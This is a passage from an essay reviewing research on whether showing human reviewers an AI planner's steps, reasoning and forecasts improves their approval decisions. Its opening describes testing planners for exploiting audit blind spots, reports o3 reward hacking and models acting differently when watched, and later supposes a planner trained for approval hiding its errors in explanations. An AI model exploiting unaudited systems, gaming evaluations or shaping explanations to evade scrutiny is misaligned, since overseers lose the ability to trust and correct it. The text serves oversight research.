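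Behaviour across varied cases can provide stronger evidence. A council can ask an AI planner to plan the same repair a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, without the planner remembering earlier attempts as a human engineer would. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* applied this idea to models whose internal workings the researchers could not inspect. They varied single actions, measured how the outcomes changed, and found that one particular choice made OpenAI's o3 more likely to cheat.

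A reviewer who is worried about blind spots can test whether a planner exploits them, without reading its reasoning, by varying what it is told about inspection. Suppose a planner routes payments for the bridge repair through the council's payroll system in 60 of 100 runs when its instructions mention that nobody audits payroll, but in only 10 of 100 when they mention an audit. The repair is the same in both cases, so the lack of an audit was probably one of the planner's reasons for using payroll, however good its stated rationale.

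Tests like this detect only the reasons that somebody thinks to vary. They also work less well if the planner behaves differently when watched, and 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes do. A planner might avoid the payroll system in every test and then use it on the real job.

Comparing plans from independent planners gives less direct evidence. If four other planners include a barrier for the same task, there is probably a good reason for one, whatever led the first planner to choose it. If only one of the five uses the payroll system, the reviewer knows what to ask about, but still doesn't know the planner's reason. An unusual choice may also be brilliant, as Move 37 was. Agreement can mislead too, since five planners shaped by the same councils may all propose a barrier, even for a bridge where it does nothing about the traffic.

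## Whether reviewers decide better when they are shown more

People who want reviewers to see a plan's steps, rationale, effects or alternatives expect this to improve the reviewers' decisions. For example, a council that has read the planner's reasoning should approve more good plans and reject more bad ones than a council that hasn't. Researchers test this by giving people plans that the researchers already know to be good or bad, varying how much the people see, and counting the right and wrong approvals.

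Many studies of explanations measure things like whether people like an explanation or trust the system that gave it, rather than whether they decide better. Those ratings are a poor guide to decisions, since people can feel that they understand a plan when they don't.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues sort people's decisions about an automated system's advice into four main kinds. The same categories apply to a reviewer's decisions about a plan.

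| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is good | proper use | disuse |
| The plan is bad | misuse | correct rejection |

(They add a fifth case, in which someone rightly overrides bad advice but then makes a different mistake.) Showing people more should increase both proper use and correct rejection. Chen and colleagues stress that it need not increase trust, because people who see more of an unreliable system should trust it less.

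An overall score can hide how an explanation changes a reviewer's decisions. Suppose 75 of a planner's 100 plans are good, and adding an explanation has the following effect.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved, out of 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Bad plans rejected, out of 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 79 |

The reviewer makes more right decisions overall, rejecting 6 good plans instead of 15, but also approves 15 bad plans instead of 10. If approving a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the total harm rises from 15 + (10 × 10) = 115 units to 6 + (15 × 10) = 156. The original score of 75 was also no better than the reviewer would have got by approving every plan unread.

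Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells good from bad, from bias, which is how ready they are to agree in general. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of good plans approved) − z(share of bad plans approved)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In this example d′ only rises from 1.09 to 1.15, so the reviewer has mostly become readier to agree.

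### The US Army's three levels

Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an AI agent should show the person supervising it. They based it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, grasp what it means and predict what will happen next. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those forecasts are.

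A reviewer would therefore learn the steps from level 1, the rationale from level 2 and the consequences from level 3. In Endsley's theory each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest someone short of time may need only the proposed actions and the expected outcome.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with a simulated agent. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on 24 missions. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered another as second best, and the student chose between them. The students saw only level 1 in eight missions, level 1 and the agent's reasoning in another eight, and all three levels in the remaining eight. The agent's recommendation was right in five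 of every eight missions, so a student who always accepted it would have scored 62.5%.

Participants made better choices as the display gave them more information. They also trusted the agent more and found the system easier to use, but they took no longer to decide and their workload did not rise. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) add in *Humans and Autonomy* that misuse and disuse were both lower at the two higher levels of information. Participants were therefore better at telling when the agent was right, rather than simply agreeing with it more often.

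In a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar base-defense task but dropped the condition with level 1 alone and separated the agent's uncertainty from its other forecasts. Participants again did best when they saw everything. According to Barnes and colleagues, the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, which matter most for safety, though proper use followed the same trend. Workload stayed the same, but this time participants took longer to decide when they had more to read, which seems reasonable if the decision matters.

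These results support showing reviewers more than a list of steps, but they don't settle which other information matters. The researchers added each level on top of the previous ones, so nobody saw the forecasts without the reasoning. People who think only consequences matter would expect reviewers shown the forecasts alone to do just as well as those who also saw the reasoning. Participants also had two plans to compare in every condition, so the experiments couldn't show how much the comparison helped them.

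### When the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes. Participants received this information in alerts, some of which favoured the second plan.

Suppose the agent recommends sending a boat because it will arrive first, and an alert warns that the harbour is closed. A participant who sees only "send the boat" has to guess whether the agent knew about the closure. A participant who also sees that the agent compared travel times and fuel can tell that it didn't, and chooses the other plan. It isn't surprising that seeing the reasoning helps with this kind of error, because the participant already knows about the closure and only needs to notice that the agent left it out.

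Real reviewers face the same situation when a plan conflicts with something only they know, as when Arlington County objected to zinc in its water. But nobody in Washington in 2000 had an alert about the crust in the lead pipes, so showing reviewers the case for lime more clearly would probably not have helped them.

The experiments are even less informative about a planner that seeks approval. The simulated agent gained nothing when a participant agreed with it, and nobody had trained it to present its reasoning in a way that participants would accept. Its explanations made its errors easier to notice, but a planner trained to win approval might learn to give explanations that obscure them. The base-defence task did not test how well reviewers would decide in that case.

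### Better decisions, or more agreement

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people decide better when they see more. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Weather and other conditions shown on a map could change these figures. A computer recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

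In half of the missions, the display showed only how the computer had rated each factor's importance. In the other half, it also listed the conditions the computer had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle, so participants could compare the list with the map. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

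Half of the students also saw whether the computer was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This had no overall benefit. When the computer was less confident, the students rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. Airline safety researchers had seen a more extreme version of this in 2006, when pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Many of the pilots said they disagreed with any advice that came with low confidence, even though some of it was right.

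Other results are more worrying. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reviews two earlier studies, by Monica Tatasciore and others, in which fuller displays made people more willing to agree with the advice. People also got better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly by accepting more good advice rather than by rejecting more bad advice. In a 2021 study by Adella Bhaskara and others, people who were shown more information rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

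How often the system is right also matters. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and others told people before each set of missions how reliable the advice would be. Seeing more of the reasoning helped people reject bad advice when they expected the system to be less reliable, but not when they expected it to be highly reliable. They may have looked at the reasoning less closely because they didn't expect errors. If so, explanations may help reviewers least with the planners they trust most.

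Reviews of this research have reached mixed conclusions. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence report, covered five studies. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but showing still more sometimes made it worse, and the findings on how much to show were "not clear-cut". Reviews published between 2020 and 2023 were more positive, concluding that people who see more can use advice more accurately without taking longer or feeling more burdened. Showing people more therefore seems to help on average, but the evidence that they reject more bad advice is weaker than the evidence that they accept more good advice. This matters because a legibility rule exists mainly to stop bad plans.

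### Complacency

People often stop checking a system that usually works. Researchers call this automation-induced complacency, and one measure of it is how often people accept wrong recommendations.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether access to an agent's reasoning prevents complacency. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated landscape while watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour.

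In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the proposed one. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations and chose better routes than those who saw no reason. Adding the age of the report undid the benefit. Participants who saw both the reason and the age were about as complacent as those who saw no reason, and both groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw only the reason.

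The age of a fog report is relevant, since fog can lift within an hour. It probably caused trouble because the participants couldn't tell whether an hour-old report was still good enough to justify a detour. A meteorologist might have known, but for the participants it was one more thing to interpret while they were busy. The experiment therefore shows that a relevant fact can make decisions worse if the reviewer can't use it, though not that short explanations are always best. A planner that meets a legibility rule by supplying every relevant fact would include many that the reviewer can't use.

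The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning now had little overall effect on complacency, but the effect varied between people. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that people who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others only when they saw the reasoning. The reasoning seemed to harm the people prone to complacency more than it helped anyone. Participants who knew about both routes also rejected more recommendations than those in the first experiment, regardless of what information RoboLeader gave them. A reviewer's knowledge of the village may therefore matter more than their knowledge of the planner's reasoning.

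Explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true. Gagan Bansal and others ran experiments with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's recommendations but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Some of the extra recommendations they accepted must therefore have been wrong.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an account by Helena Vasconcelos and others that helps to show when an explanation will protect a reviewer. In this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, so they rely too much on a system when checking is hard and less when an explanation makes it easy. This fits the military experiments fairly well. Participants could quickly compare an alert with the factors the agent had considered, whereas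 the age of a fog report gave them more to think about and nothing to compare it with.

Zana Buçinca and others found that designers can reduce over-reliance on advice by making people think harder about it. But participants preferred the less demanding systems and did worse with them. A planning company that lets its customers choose how their reviews work may therefore end up with reviews that people like more but that catch fewer problems.

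### Reviewing the work of current AI agents

The military experiments used simulated agents with a fixed set of choices. Language models can now write and carry out a plan for almost any task, and a few studies have examined how people review the models' work.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people could take part in planning and execution. Taking part often helped people fix poor plans and mistakes during execution. But it did not make their trust match whether the agent was right, and the researchers think this was probably because plausible plans misled them. Taking part also demanded more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks,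 people who changed the plan made it worse.

The study varied what people could do, not what they saw, so it doesn't show whether a fuller explanation would have helped. But it raises a problem for the view that following the steps is enough, because people trusted wrong plans even when the plans had steps that ordinary people could read and covered tasks they already knew how to do.

Sabouri and colleagues studied agents that work in spreadsheets, where a cell can display a reasonable number even when the agent has made a mistake. They first asked eight people to use an agent that paused after each step, described what it had done and highlighted the affected cells. People liked this and said it made checking easier. They had a fair grasp of the steps but lacked contrastive understanding, because the explanations often didn't tell them why the agent had made a particular choice. One participant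 complained that the agent didn't say why it had picked one option out of several. Participants were also often unsure what to question, and all eight wanted something like a second reviewer.

The researchers then built a fuller version called PISTA, which explained the reason for each step, displayed the formulas and suggested questions and alternatives. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a plain agent that made all its changes at once and summarised them. Afterwards they explained aloud what each agent had done and why. Their explanations contained an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 with the plain agent. The participants also felt more in control with PISTA and trusted it more.

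Their results hardly differed, though. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the plain agent, and noticed about 2.1 problems per session with PISTA compared with 1.8. With only sixteen people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. PISTA also gave them better ways to correct the agent, so any benefit may not have come from the extra information. Still, it seems people can learn much more about what an agent did without getting much more of the task right. One participant said that because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". This is how complacency would begin, but we can't tell from one remark how common it was.

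A contrastive explanation should suit people who want to know why an agent chose one option over another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared such explanations with full ones. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it did so contains six items, including that Ann isn't in her office and that the agent prefers coffee from the kitchen to coffee from a shop. A contrastive explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's contains only two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that card.

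Winikoff showed people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations, and analysed 104 people's answers. Some saw full explanations, some saw contrastive ones and the rest saw none. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't rate the explanations as better, and when all the participants compared the two types directly, their preferences varied with the situation. In two of the six situations, people who saw full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence.

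The alternative contrasted with the robot's action may have mattered too. In one situation, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Someone who wondered why the robot had turned it at that moment would have learned nothing useful, because the explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready.

The people who saw full explanations had less confidence in the systems, which is a problem only if the systems deserved more. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, and he asked people for their opinions without giving them a plan to accept or reject. The study therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations would help a reviewer catch a bad plan. They might raise trust in a bad system as much as in a good one.

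### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can mark a spreadsheet right or wrong within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a plan works if it is for a research project or a city's water. Until then, the best available standard is often what other experts think.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experts agree about plans, using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked whether one pair's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

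Before the discussions, the experts agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reader can quickly correct. For the final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate that experts agree on 77% of these. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time.

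The experts could read the proposals in full, and the proposals were in their own field. If they agree on only about three-quarters of the clearest cases, the result of a legibility rule that relies on one expert will often depend on which expert is chosen. Discussion takes little effort and seems worth adding, although the rise to 68% came partly from dropping the less confident preferences.

But the experts could agree and still be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Experts who trained in the same field may share a mistaken belief, and talking to one another could make them agree on it more firmly.

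### Plans beyond the reviewer's ability

All the plans in these studies were small enough for a person to judge, at least in principle. A student with a few more minutes could have worked out which vehicle to send, and a financial analyst could check the spreadsheet. People want AI planners largely for plans that no person could have written, and we can't tell from these experiments whether seeing more of such a plan would help a reviewer. It might have no effect, or mainly make the reviewer more confident.

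The agents in the military studies were also wrong often, in a quarter to three-eighths of the missions where the reports give a figure. If a planner produces one bad plan in a thousand and its reviewer reads ten plans a week, the reviewer will see a bad plan about once every two years, after approving hundreds of good ones. The experiment that told people how reliable the advice would be suggests that explanations may help least when bad plans are that rare. But a real reviewer may have weeks to study a plan and can call a specialist, unlike a student with 25 seconds.

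Researchers could get closer to the hard case by testing people on plans that they can't evaluate themselves but specialists can. They might ask city councillors to review a chemist's plans, some with hidden flaws, and show separate groups the steps, the reasoning, the forecasts or the rejected alternatives. Researchers could then measure what each kind of information adds, which they could not do in the experiments with the Army's levels. They could also train an AI system to seek the councillors' approval, using their past approvals, and test whether its explanations still helped them.

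Even that would work only if some specialist could find the flaw. Experimenters have to count a plan as good if nobody can find a flaw in it. A panel of experts in 2000 would probably have judged Washington's switch to chloramine a good plan, and a reviewer who rejected it because of the lead pipes would have lost a point.
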